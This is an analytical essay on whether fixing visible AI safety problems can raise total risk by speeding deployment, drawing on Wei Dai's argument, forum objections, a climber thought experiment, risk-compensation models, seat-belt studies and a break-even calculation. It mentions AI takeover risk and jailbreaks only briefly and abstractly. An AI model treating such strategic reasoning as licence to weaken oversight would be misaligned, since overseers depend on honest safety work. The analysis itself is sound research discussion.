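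Dai draws a second conclusion about researchers who do try to solve an illegible problem. If they make it legible before they solve it, their work can turn from useful to harmful while other illegible problems remain. Suppose a researcher begins to study the bad advice, and her early results alarm the laboratory's managers into postponing the release. Until then, she was working on a flaw that would have reached the public. After the postponement, each step towards a solution brings the release closer and leaves less time in which other flaws might be found. Dai thinks that organisations worried about existential risk should be ready to change direction at this point. The problem may still be solved after they leave, because a company that cannot release its model has a strong reason to assign its own engineers to it.

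A commenter objected that this argument treats legibility as all or nothing. If a problem becomes legible gradually, trying to solve it may be a good way to make it more legible. That seems right for the early stages. Managers who would not follow an abstract description of the bad advice might follow a demonstration of a partial fix changing the advice on a hundred questions, and producing one requires working on the fix. It is less clear when the researcher should stop. She would have to notice when another month's work would do more to bring release forward than to convince the people waiting for it, and she has no obvious way to measure either effect.

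Will Petillo, another commenter, asked whether leaders understand how risky it is to count only legible problems as real ones, and Dai replied that this may itself be the most important illegible problem. He returned to the idea in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, suggesting that it might do more good to convince leaders that important problems they cannot see probably exist. They would then hesitate to deploy powerful systems even when every problem they know about looks solved. This may be a shortcut, since nobody would have to explain subjects like metaethics to them. But the warning applies equally to safe and dangerous systems, so it gives leaders no way to tell when to stop waiting. The reader who complained about navel-gazing would have found the argument more convincing with one example of a problem that once looked esoteric and later proved obviously important.

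### Whether leaders wait

Most of the objections in the discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* concern the halt assumption. The commenter who named it pointed out that alignment problems plainly remain unsolved and that nobody in charge is moving to halt AI development. About a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to make leaders deploy a system even if they were shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third blamed the software industry's habit of rushing releases, which began when programs moved from discs to servers, because users can find the faults and companies can fix them with an update.

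These are impressions more than evidence, and the Pentagon's contract concerns what a customer will buy, not what a developer will hold back. A commenter who shared some of the pessimism noted that current models are not very dangerous, so a company that releases them hastily might still be careful with a system that could kill people.

Dai answered by narrowing his claim. Anyone who doubts that leaders wait for legible problems to be fixed can replace "legible safety problems" with problems that are likely to hold back deployment, and the conclusion still follows for those. The reply is sound, but it makes the first premise true by definition, and the disagreement becomes which visible problems, if any, delay a release. If only one in twenty does, the argument applies only to those, and a researcher has to work out which they are before she can use it.

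A different objection, from one commenter, is that alignment is already legible and that elites ignore it because of power, money and the arms race. On this view, not building dangerous AI is safe but extremely expensive. "Find something cheap enough, and elites will magically understand alignment overnight," the commenter wrote. This is a blunt case for lowering the alignment tax, and it reverses Dai's ranking, because a cheap fix would make people see the problem.

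A reader of Dai's list similarly argued that a chief executive worried enough to slow down would face pressure from investors, lose the job or lose the race. Dai was unsure how much of the trouble comes from conflicting interests and how much from mistakes. He agreed that markets are a problem and thought the remedy would have to be something like international agreements and government regulation. If so, governments are the audience that most needs to understand illegible problems, since a well-informed executive may be unable to act alone.

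### Work that delays nothing

Much safety work on legible problems has no obvious effect on release dates. One commenter gave the example of a model spec, a document that sets out how a company wants its models to behave. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic or anyone else would slow down because its spec was mediocre. If Carlsmith did not work on the spec, dangerously capable AI would arrive just as fast, but with a worse spec. That would raise the risk of an AI takeover and lower the value of the future even without a takeover.

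Dai's narrower claim does not apply to such work, since a poor spec does not hold back deployment. This saves the argument but weakens its original example, Carlsmith's work at Anthropic. If that work brings no release forward, Dai can object only that Carlsmith could have spent his time better. Another commenter suggested that a good way to make illegible problems legible is to think about them, then join Anthropic and explain them to colleagues there. Dai called this a good point and hoped that Carlsmith would do more of it.

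Failed research on a legible problem can even delay a release. Jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, are easy for companies and policymakers to understand. A commenter observed that if defences against them keep failing, the published results support more cautious policy. Nobody can show that a defence fails without first building it, so a researcher cannot know at the outset whether her project will shorten or lengthen the wait for release. The projects that look likely to succeed soonest are presumably the most likely to shorten it.

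### Solving problems when they are easiest to solve

The commenter who raised the model spec also argued that legible problems are better targets because researchers can make more progress on them. The most valuable time for safety work may be just before AI becomes dangerously capable. By then researchers can build model organisms, which are models with a deliberately induced flaw, and test remedies on them. These experiments also make the flaw visible to everyone else. Dai compares problems as if progress were equally easy on all of them, but in practice progress is easier on more legible problems. The commenter granted that more people will be working on such problems by then, so each additional researcher will matter less.

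Whether this helps again depends on the halt assumption. If leaders will release on a fixed date regardless, it is better to work where progress is fast, so that the remedy is ready in time. If they will wait for the remedy, finding it faster shortens the wait, which is why rapid progress worries Dai. Christiano had earlier defended work on present-day models by arguing that it produces knowledge needed for harder alignment problems. That defence holds even if leaders do wait, and is best discussed with the history of RLHF.

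Other critics doubted that the illegible problems matter enough to justify the switch. The commenter who stated the halt assumption described a possible world, without claiming it is the actual one, in which the legible problems are also the important ones, leaders do not wait, and Dai's advice diverts scarce talent from urgent problems to unimportant ones. This commenter thought that most of the philosophical problems could be left until after AGI, provided that the AGI is corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it. Dai replied by linking to his worry about human morality. Somebody has to decide when to correct the AI and in what direction, and the people who decide may be the ones with the frightening values. A commenter on his later list argued that if a problem has been around for years and nobody has clearly explained how it leads to catastrophe, it probably doesn't.

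This last argument has some force against the most abstract entries, such as the foundations of probability theory. It has much less force against the entry about power, where the story is easy to tell and the only difficulty is testing it.

### "Good things are good"

The AI researcher John Wentworth came close to Dai's conclusion but was suspicious of his argument for it. He was less worried that fixes cause overconfidence than that they make hidden problems worse, and his main example was RLHF. Dai's argument fit a pattern Wentworth distrusted, in which someone opposes a plainly good change because other people will respond to it badly. The standard reply to such arguments is that "good things are good", and a more sophisticated one is to solve the bad response. Wentworth did not quite endorse either reply.

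Dai asked how his own argument differs from the familiar one against research on AI capabilities, which many people in AI safety avoid because making systems more powerful brings dangerous AI closer. Wentworth answered that capabilities researchers directly build a dangerous thing, whereas a safety fix does harm only through other people's bad decisions. Dai replied that a theoretical advance may be very useful for capabilities without building anything, and that even a more powerful AI does harm only if other people deploy it too early or fail to secure it. Capabilities researchers could equally say that good things are good, since everyone eventually wants an AI that is both safe and powerful.

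Dai seems right that both kinds of work do much of their harm through what others decide. But his comparison leaves out that a safety fix, unlike a capabilities advance, removes a danger as well as changing the release date. This difference disappears if the halt assumption holds, because leaders would have kept the danger out of the released system anyway, but giving that assumption a 30% chance still leaves a 70% chance that the fix removes a real danger.

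Wentworth also has a practical reason for suspicion. Researchers can test a fix's direct effect in a laboratory, but they can only guess at its effect on executives' decisions, and people are bad at predicting such effects. One commenter thought that fear of advancing capabilities has already stopped researchers from trying new and concrete alignment ideas, and that the lost progress outweighs the harm prevented. Others in the thread disagreed, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure this. A norm against solving legible problems might frighten researchers in the same way.

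### Choosing problems that a laboratory will miss

LessWrong's editors featured the post. The editor who announced this called the argument simple and obvious but said they had never heard it before. Dai was dismayed that nobody seemed to have written it down in two or three decades of discussion. Forum users were still linking to the post in May 2026.

A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* thought its argument was less novel, seeing it as ordinary replaceability reasoning, which asks whether others would soon have done the same work. The commenter said the core of it already appears in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety research group Redwood Research. Shlegeris imagines a laboratory about to deploy an AI powerful enough to transform the world, with less careful rivals not far behind. He assumes the laboratory's staff will handle the alignment problems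 as intelligently as they can, and asks what technical research he could do now to improve their plan.

The commenter, who admits to some interpretation, translates Shlegeris's approach into Dai's terms as looking for problems that Shlegeris can see and the laboratory cannot yet see, but will see by the time it has to decide. If none of the laboratory's staff are working on a problem, that is the sign that the laboratory does not see it.

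Both methods steer researchers away from problems that companies are already solving, but they differ on the effect of solving such a problem. In Shlegeris's scenario, the laboratory has rivals close behind and cannot wait long, so a fix may determine whether it deploys the system with the problem or without it. In Dai's scenario, the leaders can wait until the problem is fixed, so fixing it sooner leads them to deploy sooner. The same research project could therefore be excellent in one scenario and harmful in the other. The idea that researchers should look for neglected problems is older than Dai's post, but it does not imply that solving a recognised problem can do net harm.

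The commenter thought Dai and researchers who work on today's kind of AI really disagree about two factual questions, which problems leaders already see and which they will see later. Dai treats most work on current models as legible. The researchers who do it often believe executives and policymakers fail to see much of what they study. They also expect more capable systems to make dangers obvious to everyone, as the release of ChatGPT and reports of users with delusions have begun to do, so they would rather prepare remedies than persuade people. Dai expects some philosophical problems to stay obscure until it is too late, and both expectations could be right for different problems.

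### How much time the illegible problems need

The argument's last step is that researchers needed the lost time. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks that some risks other than an AI takeover probably cannot be reduced to an acceptable level without pausing AI development, perhaps for several decades. Protecting the welfare of AI systems may require understanding consciousness. Defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require explaining how philosophical reasoning works, and comparable fields of philosophy have taken decades to achieve less. He worries that a new movement to solve these problems would produce people whose careers depend on believing that they have solutions, which would make it harder to agree on a pause.

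Estimates this long make a six-month delay look almost worthless. Dai's own list includes a reason to think so, namely that AI risks are highly disjunctive (any one of many could lead to disaster), so short pauses may be worth surprisingly little compared with long ones. To see why, suppose there are three grave illegible problems, the future goes well only if researchers solve all of them, and success on one is independent of success on the others.

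| Chance of solving each problem in time | Chance of solving all three |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 73% |

Extra work that raises each chance from 10% to 20% adds less than one percentage point to the chance of a good outcome, while raising each from 80% to 90% adds about 22 points. So if the world will deploy AGI in a few years regardless, and the problems need decades of work, a fix that brings release forward by six months does very little harm. It does serious harm only if a long wait is under way, or if the visible problem it solves would have caused one.

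Some who agree with Dai about the difficulty deny that such a wait is possible. One person who replied to him predicts that politics will allow at most a "speed bump", too short to help with any of the risks he lists. If that is right, the months lost by solving a visible problem would not have been enough to solve the hidden ones anyway. Another critic feared that philosophers would set themselves an unsolvable task, then use the lack of a solution to justify policies with large downsides, such as pauses.

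But some illegible problems are ordinary technical flaws that nobody has noticed yet, rather than questions about consciousness or the nature of philosophy. The bad advice in the biology example is one. A team of testers could plausibly find it in six months, so for flaws like this, a release in March instead of September may be a real loss.

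## Safety measures offset by riskier behaviour

Dai's worry about earlier releases is one case of a more general worry that a safety measure can do harm through what it allows people to do next. Philosophers have put this worry in its most extreme form, economists have modelled it, and road-safety researchers have argued over data on it for half a century.

### A climber who is certain to fall

Cappelen and colleagues imagine a rock climber who cannot finish her climb. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her get higher, but she would still fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, and a fall from much higher could kill her, so it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk.

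AI safety measures may be like the chalk, according to an argument with four premises:

1. Certain failure: a serious AI safety failure will happen.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome for the world.
3. Comparison: with safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Common decency: nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

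The philosophers use "failure" to mean something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Only the first premise is a claim of certainty. The second and third are about averages, so the argument still works if some places below the cliff have pillows and others have spikes, as long as high falls are worse on average.

The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising scalpels, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time. Maintenance checklists may have helped aircraft grow larger, which made the worst crashes worse, but most people think the benefits of air travel outweigh this. Cappelen and colleagues present their argument as a puzzle, since the reasoning looks sound but few people can accept the conclusion. They challenge the reader to find the faulty premise.

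Dai's argument depends on which problems leaders can see. The climber argument does not, but it assumes that a failure is sure to come, which Dai does not assume. The two arguments also have different implications for the unnoticed bad advice in the biology example. Dai would welcome a fix, but on the climber argument, fixing it could be like giving the climber more chalk, because the first failure could be postponed until AI is more powerful.

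### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three families. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. It is not enough for them to show that disasters will become rarer, since a longer wait for the next disaster also means a more powerful AI when it comes. The philosophers see three obstacles to the improvement that optimists need:

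- Bottlenecking: every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a physical off switch, and this limits how reliable it can be.
- The perfection barrier: near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, much as a dart player finds it far harder to hit the centre of the bullseye than to hit the board. Causing damage requires no such precision.
- Equilibrium fluctuation: AI could help to make AI safe, but even if its protective and destructive abilities are equal on average, the balance will vary. One period in which destruction is ahead may be enough for a catastrophe, and the later it comes, the worse it will be.

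Mitigation means softening the fall, for example by putting a net under the climber. The philosophers raise the same obstacles to mitigation and add that undoing harm is harder than preventing it. Mitigation can also make the date of failure less predictable, which increases the expected harm if harm grows steeply with time. Suppose harm equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 then does 100 units of harm. Equal chances of a failure in year 5 and year 15 give an average of 125 units, although the average date is the same.

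They concede that providing handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because although handles would help the climber get higher, she could also grab them as she fell. Many AI safeguards seem more like handles than chalk. For example, a program that monitors conversations for weapons requests makes a disaster less likely, and can also help a company find and stop the misuse once something has gone wrong.

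Holists object to judging a safety measure by the first failure alone. Some hope that people will learn from a serious failure, and others think that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. A third group imagines a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but is still obviously right.

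Cappelen and colleagues reply to those who hope to learn from failure that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. They consider the benefits of AI too speculative to rely on. Against the terrorist example, they point out that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen, and that the loss of the village might lead to precautions that save the town. Safety measures could also make the final catastrophe come sooner, because an AI that seems safe attracts more funding.

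### Which premise is weakest

Relaxing the premise that failure is certain may achieve little, though it looks like the easiest premise to attack. Suppose a low fall does 1 unit of harm and a high fall does 100, and chalk gives the climber an even chance of reaching the top. The expected harm is 1 without chalk and 50 with it. Chalk is worth giving only if it raises her chance of success above 99%. An optimist who thinks harm grows this steeply therefore has to think success is almost certain.

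The second premise is weaker, because a worse first failure need not make the world worse overall. Cappelen and colleagues write that holists challenge the third premise, but a holist can accept that safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful, while denying that this increases the total harm.

A climber who breaks bones in a fall stops climbing, but after an AI disaster developers would still have their knowledge and computers, and they might continue from the height at which they fell. Suppose a low fall does 1 unit of harm and a high fall does 100. If the low fall ends the climb, refusing the climber chalk reduces the harm from 100 to 1. If she continues and later falls from the height where she would have fallen anyway, refusing the chalk increases the total harm from 100 to 101. Replying that the same reasoning applies to every climb does not answer this objection,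 because that reply assumes each climb starts from the ground.

The argument therefore needs an early disaster to stop AI development, or at least to lead to precautions that prevent later ones. This resembles the halt assumption, except that people stop after a disaster instead of before one. Governments seem more likely to stop AI after 10,000 deaths than companies are to wait because of a test result. But a mild failure might not be enough. In a footnote, the philosophers consider someone who thinks only a severe failure would end all climbing, and admit they have no decisive argument against this view.

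### Partial, full and more than full offset

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which cancels part or all of the measure's benefit. Economists study people who decide to be less careful in this way. The climber makes no such decision, though her chalk affects how high she can go.

Suppose better brakes would reduce a driver's yearly chance of a crash from 2% to 1% if he drove as before. If he drives a little faster and the chance rises to 1.5%, the offset is partial. If he drives so much faster that it returns to 2%, the offset is full. If it rises to 2.5%, the offset is more than full, and he is less safe than he was with the old brakes.

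Phil Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*, posted on the EA Forum in May 2024, uses a simple model to show that sensible behaviour can produce more than a partial offset, contrary to what many people assume. Researchers outside an AI laboratory first do an amount of safety work, S. The laboratory then chooses C, which represents how capable its AI is and how widely it is deployed. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe, which is worth 0 to the laboratory, or turns out to be safe, which is worth C + k, where k is the value the laboratory places on life without the AI, compared with the catastrophe.

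The probability of survival in the model is e^(−C/S). It is 100% when C is zero and falls as C rises, but more slowly if there has been more safety work. The laboratory chooses C to maximise its expected value:

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Per unit of C, a small increase raises the value of success by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/S. The laboratory stops increasing C when the two proportions are equal, at C = S − k, where the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)). If S is smaller than k, the laboratory deploys nothing.

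If k is zero, meaning the laboratory thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe, riskier behaviour fully offsets safety work, and the probability of survival stays at about 37%. If k is positive, as it presumably is for most people, safety work beyond S = k lowers the probability of survival. Safety work raises that probability only if the laboratory considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

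Setting k to 1 gives the following probabilities of survival. In the last column, the laboratory gains nothing from raising C above 3.

| Safety work (S) | C stays at 1 | Laboratory chooses C freely | Laboratory chooses C up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% (C = 0) | 100% (C = 0) |
| 2 | 61% | 61% (C = 1) | 61% (C = 1) |
| 4 | 78% | 47% (C = 3) | 47% (C = 3) |
| 10 | 90% | 41% (C = 9) | 74% (C = 3) |
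| 100 | 99% | 37% (C = 99) | 97% (C = 3) |

The second column shows what a researcher sees if she tests her method on a system that does not change. The third shows what happens when the laboratory responds to the same safety work. At first the technology is so dangerous that the laboratory does not deploy it, and everyone survives. Safety work then makes the technology worth deploying, which introduces some risk. Trammell compares this with early aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and fewer planes would crash.

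The last column is more realistic, because what people can gain by taking more risk is usually limited. Survival falls at first, then rises once the laboratory has reached the limit. Aviation seems to have followed this pattern. An airline that flew as recklessly as possible would save its passengers only a few minutes and a little money, so later safety improvements mostly reduced the number of crashes per flight.

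### Who loses when safety work backfires

In this model, as S rises from 1 to 4, the laboratory's expected value rises from 1 to about 1.9, even though the chance of survival falls from 100% to 47%. The laboratory is therefore not making a mistake when it accepts the danger to get what the AI can do. Whether the safety work has done harm depends on how much an outsider values life without the AI. An outsider who valued it at 1.6 instead of 1 would already prefer the first row of the table to the second.

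The argument that safety measures backfire therefore depends on some disagreement between the laboratory and everyone else. One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that AI developers and safety researchers want very different things, and thought they disagree more about the size of the risk. Trammell thought their values do differ, but accepted that disagreement about the facts could matter more.

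Such misjudgements can make risk compensation stronger or weaker. If the laboratory always believes that the amount of safety work is double the true amount, it chooses C = 2S − k. With k at zero, the chance of survival drops from 37% to about 14%, but further safety work still doesn't change it. The offset grows if each improvement looks more effective than it is. The worst kind of method is therefore one that persuades managers but does little for safety. Trammell recommends improvements that look less effective than they are.

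The precise numbers mean little because they come from a formula chosen for convenience. The result also depends on how much safety concerns limit what the laboratory deploys. A developer already deploying as much as is useful cannot respond to a fix by taking more risk. Another commenter thought that developers were not holding back much in 2024 and perhaps never would. Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected restraint to grow as systems became more valuable and more dangerous. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 fits that expectation, though one decision does not show how much restraint there is.

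The model also leaves out two opposing effects. A laboratory may do less of its own safety work when outsiders do more, which makes outside work less useful. But laboratories need time to build and deploy something more dangerous, and until they do, a fix reduces risk. Trammell thinks risk compensation is usually partial because of this delay and because people often aren't holding back much.

His main practical advice is to work on making systems safer if developers will deploy them anyway, but to avoid work that would also make more powerful systems safer when fear is keeping those off the market. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini partly fit this advice because Gemini was already in use. Governments could also require a safety measure and limit capability at the same time, so that developers couldn't offset the measure.

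### Seat belts and pedestrians

In the 1960s the US government began to require safety features in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and dual brakes among them. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. The economist Sam Peltzman compared this prediction with the trend in actual deaths. In *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), he concluded that drivers' responses had cancelled almost all of the benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

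Other researchers soon challenged this result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman had combined different kinds of death and to his indirect measures. After correcting for these problems, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths among car occupants and had not affected pedestrians. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but its effect was much smaller than the protection from safety devices.

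National trends make it hard to separate the effect of a new safety rule from other changes at the same time. Seat belt laws offer a better test because American states introduced them in different years, beginning with New York in December 1984. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses data from all fifty states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths outside cars should rise as more drivers wear them.

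States with higher belt use had more deaths among car occupants, probably because people are more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous. To avoid this bias, Cohen and Einav followed each state over time and looked at the changes in belt use that came from the laws. The laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points where police could fine only drivers they had stopped for another offence, and by about 22 points where police could stop drivers for not wearing a belt. Each extra point saved an estimated 136 lives a year. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

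Raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save an estimated 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the government had predicted. Careless driving by people who feel protected might explain part of the gap. But the government's figure may have been too high, and the lack of a clear effect on pedestrians is evidence against the careless driving explanation.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 and newer statistical methods. Laws that let police stop drivers for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. The main estimates again showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars, even four or more years after a law took effect, so a large effect is unlikely to have been missed because driving habits changed slowly. Some alternative analyses found an increase. When Anderson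 and colleagues gave more weight to populous states, for instance, a switch to stricter enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions.

Even if that increase is real, it would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. In the earlier study's data, about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 people outside cars died each year. Preventing 5% of occupant deaths would save 1,750 lives a year, so deaths outside cars would have to rise by 35% to offset that. The 5% already accounts for any extra deaths from occupants' own carelessness. A full offset therefore seems very unlikely for seat belts, but a small partial one remains possible.

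### Racing drivers and AI companies

Racing drivers seem to compensate much more than ordinary ones. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Trammell cites similar evidence from NASCAR, the American stock car series, and plausibly explains the difference by noting that driving slightly faster can win a race but saves only a few minutes on an ordinary journey.

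AI companies look more like racing drivers than ordinary motorists. They are few, they watch their rivals closely, and a small lead may be very valuable. They are also likely to notice a safety improvement quickly, because their staff test models before release, whereas a motorist may take years to learn how well an airbag works. This suggests that AI companies would respond more strongly and quickly to safety improvements than motorists did to seat belts.

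The comparison with driving fails in other ways. A racing driver risks his own life, while most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no part in the decision, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study. States required drivers to wear seat belts, but an AI company can often choose whether to use a fix and what to release with it. Seat belts also did not make a new kind of journey possible, whereas an AI safety fix might remove the last objection to releasing a model. Such a fix may change behaviour much more than one that makes an existing product slightly safer.

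The greatest difficulty in measuring this effect in AI is the lack of data. Road-safety researchers can count tens of thousands of deaths a year, whereas AI has only a handful of leading developers and has caused no existential catastrophes. If a fix raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 1.5%, nobody could detect the change from the record of catastrophes. Researchers can only study earlier steps, such as whether developers with a new safeguard release more capable models sooner.

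The usual methods of road safety research can miss risk compensation, even with so many deaths to count. Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that a crash test measures how well a belt protects someone in a given crash, but not whether the belt changes how people drive. Police reports cover only drivers who have crashed, so they leave out accidents that did not happen. Comparisons between states avoid these problems but can answer only a few questions. In earlier work with Fred Mannering, Winston and Maheshri found that riskier driving seemed to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. They call their verdict on the field stringent, and other specialists may find it too harsh.

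The point about crash tests applies directly to AI. When a company reports that a classifier blocks almost all attempts to get weapons advice, it has measured protection with everything else held constant. The test doesn't measure how having a working classifier affects which model the company releases.

Developers probably differ in how much more risk they take after a safety fix. A company that hardly worries about a danger already releases almost everything it wants to, so a fix makes its models safer and changes little else. A careful company has been holding something back and may release it once the fix is ready. If so, risk compensation is strongest among the developers who take safety most seriously, who are also the most likely to adopt the fix.

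## The condition under which a cheaper fix lowers total risk

Whether the researcher should hand over her fix depends largely on how likely the developer is to wait if she withholds it. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate how high that chance must be before the fix does net harm, and which facts the two sides need to argue about.

### The break-even chance of waiting

Four quantities matter, with risk measured as the chance of a catastrophe in percentage points:

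- w is the chance that the developer waits if it does not get the fix.
- D is the number of months it would wait.
- v is the fall in risk from the remaining flaws for each month of waiting.
- r is the risk from the visible flaw if the developer releases the model with it.

Assume that a developer who waits solves the visible flaw before release, and that a developer who gets the fix releases at once.

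With probability 1 − w, the developer would have released the model immediately, visible flaw included. The fix removes that flaw, so its expected benefit is (1 − w)r. With probability w, the developer would have waited, and the remaining flaws would have become less dangerous by Dv. The fix ends the wait, so its expected cost is wDv. It lowers total risk when

(1 − w)r > wDv

This holds as long as w is below r/(r + Dv), the break-even value.

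Suppose the visible flaw carries a risk of 5 points, any wait by the developer would last three months, and each month of waiting lowers the remaining risk by 1 point. The fix then leaves total risk unchanged if the chance that the developer would wait without it is 62.5%. If that chance is 50%, the fix prevents 2.5 points of risk and adds 1.5, so total risk falls by 1 point. If it is 90%, the fix prevents only 0.5 points and adds 2.7, so total risk rises by 2.2 points.

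Dai's halt assumption amounts to setting w at 100%. The fix then has no benefit, and it does harm if waiting would have done any good. If developers never wait, w is zero and the fix can only help. Between these extremes, a small difference in w can reverse the advice. With the numbers above, someone should hand over the fix if they put the chance of waiting at 60%, but not if they put it at 65%.

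The condition depends on how much the risk from the hidden flaws would fall during the extra time, not on how large that risk is. If a hidden flaw carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and would still carry a 40% risk after three months of waiting, losing those months does not increase the risk. Critics of the fix therefore have to show that somebody would make progress on the hidden flaws in the time available, not just that the flaws are serious.

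A more serious visible flaw poses a greater risk, but it also makes the developer more likely to wait for a fix. Suppose one flaw carries a risk of 20 points and has a 95% chance of making the developer wait three months. Fixing it prevents 1 point of expected risk but adds 2.85 points by removing the reason to wait. Another flaw carries a risk of half a point and has a 5% chance of causing the same wait. Fixing it prevents about 0.48 points and adds 0.15. The researcher therefore does more good by fixing the minor flaw, although nearly everyone would tell her to work on the serious one.

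Replaceability does not always change break-even. In the biology example, the laboratory would wait six months without the fix, which puts break-even at 45% if r and v stay the same. If its own engineers would have had an equivalent method after one month, the researcher's fix removes only one month of waiting. The benefit also shrinks, because a laboratory that had released the flawed model would have repaired it a month later. If the harm from the flaw builds up evenly over the six months, the benefit and the lost waiting both fall to a sixth, and break-even stays at 45%. But if anyone can download the model, the developer cannot repair copies that people already have. The fix then keeps its full benefit of 5 points while removing only one month of waiting, so break-even rises to 83%.

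The comparison so far has been between having a fix and having none, but often a fix already exists and somebody makes it cheaper. A developer that would have adopted the expensive version is about as safe as before, so the change matters only for developers that would have rejected it. The same condition applies to them, with w now the chance that a developer that rejects the expensive version holds its model back instead of releasing it unprotected.

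### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table keeps the original numbers (r = 5, D = 3, v = 1) and changes one assumption in each row. A minus sign means the fix lowers total risk.

| Assumption | Break-even w | Change in risk if w = 50% | Change in risk if w = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | 62.5% | −1.0 | +2.2 |
| A rival releases a model with the same hidden flaws after one month | 83.3% | −2.0 | +0.4 |
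| Laggards adopt the fix too, which prevents a further 2 points of risk | 87.5% | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| The fix hides other flaws, which adds 1 point of risk | 50% | 0 | +3.2 |
| Only half the waiting time goes to safety work | 76.9% | −1.75 | +0.85 |

If a rival does not wait, the hidden flaws reach the public through the rival's model, and the developer's second and third months of waiting achieve nothing. The table may even overstate the benefit of the first month, because a developer that sees a rival about to release is less likely to wait at all. However, the table understates the benefit of waiting if the developer's own model would have been more capable, and so more dangerous, than the rival's.

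In the third row, several less advanced companies would release models with the visible flaw whatever the leader does. If they adopt the cheap fix, it reduces their risk even if the leader was certain to wait. If their adoption prevented at least 3 points of risk, the fix would not raise total risk, however likely the leader was to wait. This is the strongest argument for making safe methods cheap, but it has two limits. A leader that waited would eventually solve the problem itself and might publish the solution, so the researcher can take credit only for the risk prevented in the months before then. And where the danger is misuse, adoption may prevent very little until the last of these companies adopts the fix.

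Masking is the only change in the table that weakens the case for the fix. If a fix also hides the signs of flaws it doesn't correct, people are less likely to notice those flaws, whether or not the developer would have waited. The table assumes that a developer who waits finds a solution without this drawback. If the developer's own solution would hide just as much, the researcher's fix adds masking only where the developer would have released at once, and break-even is 57% instead of 50%.

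The last row is about how the developer spends the wait. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition gives developers a reason to put people and AI labour into capabilities instead of safety, and that racing leaves researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability. If neither the developer nor anyone else spent any of the wait on safety work, the fix would have no downside.

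Three of the four changes favour handing over the fix, partly because the original numbers were tilted towards waiting. They were based on the assumptions that no rival would spoil the wait and that every month of it would be well used. Anyone who started with a v of 0.3 would already have allowed for these doubts and should not count them again.

### Races in which companies choose their own safety

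The condition treats the chance of waiting as fixed and allows the developer only two options. Economists and political scientists have built models in which competitors also choose how much to spend on safety. Most of these models barely cover hidden flaws, but they show how a lower price for safety changes competitors' choices.

One of the simplest models is a race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends. Each company gives up some of its capability for safety. The company with the most capability left wins the race, and the chance of disaster depends on the winner's level of safety. The companies' initial capabilities are drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, on a scale where complete safety requires giving up 1 unit. A fix that lets companies give up a smaller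 share of their capability for the same protection raises μ.

Take two companies that know each other's capability and think that losing the race is as bad as a disaster. The model's formula gives these risks:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 4 | 23% |

In this model, the leader uses its whole advantage over the other company to increase safety, up to the point of complete safety. When safety gets cheaper, the same advantage yields more of it. This result supports making safety cheap, but in the model somebody always finishes the race and no one can choose to wait. The result therefore applies to the case where w is zero, in which the simple condition also favours the fix.

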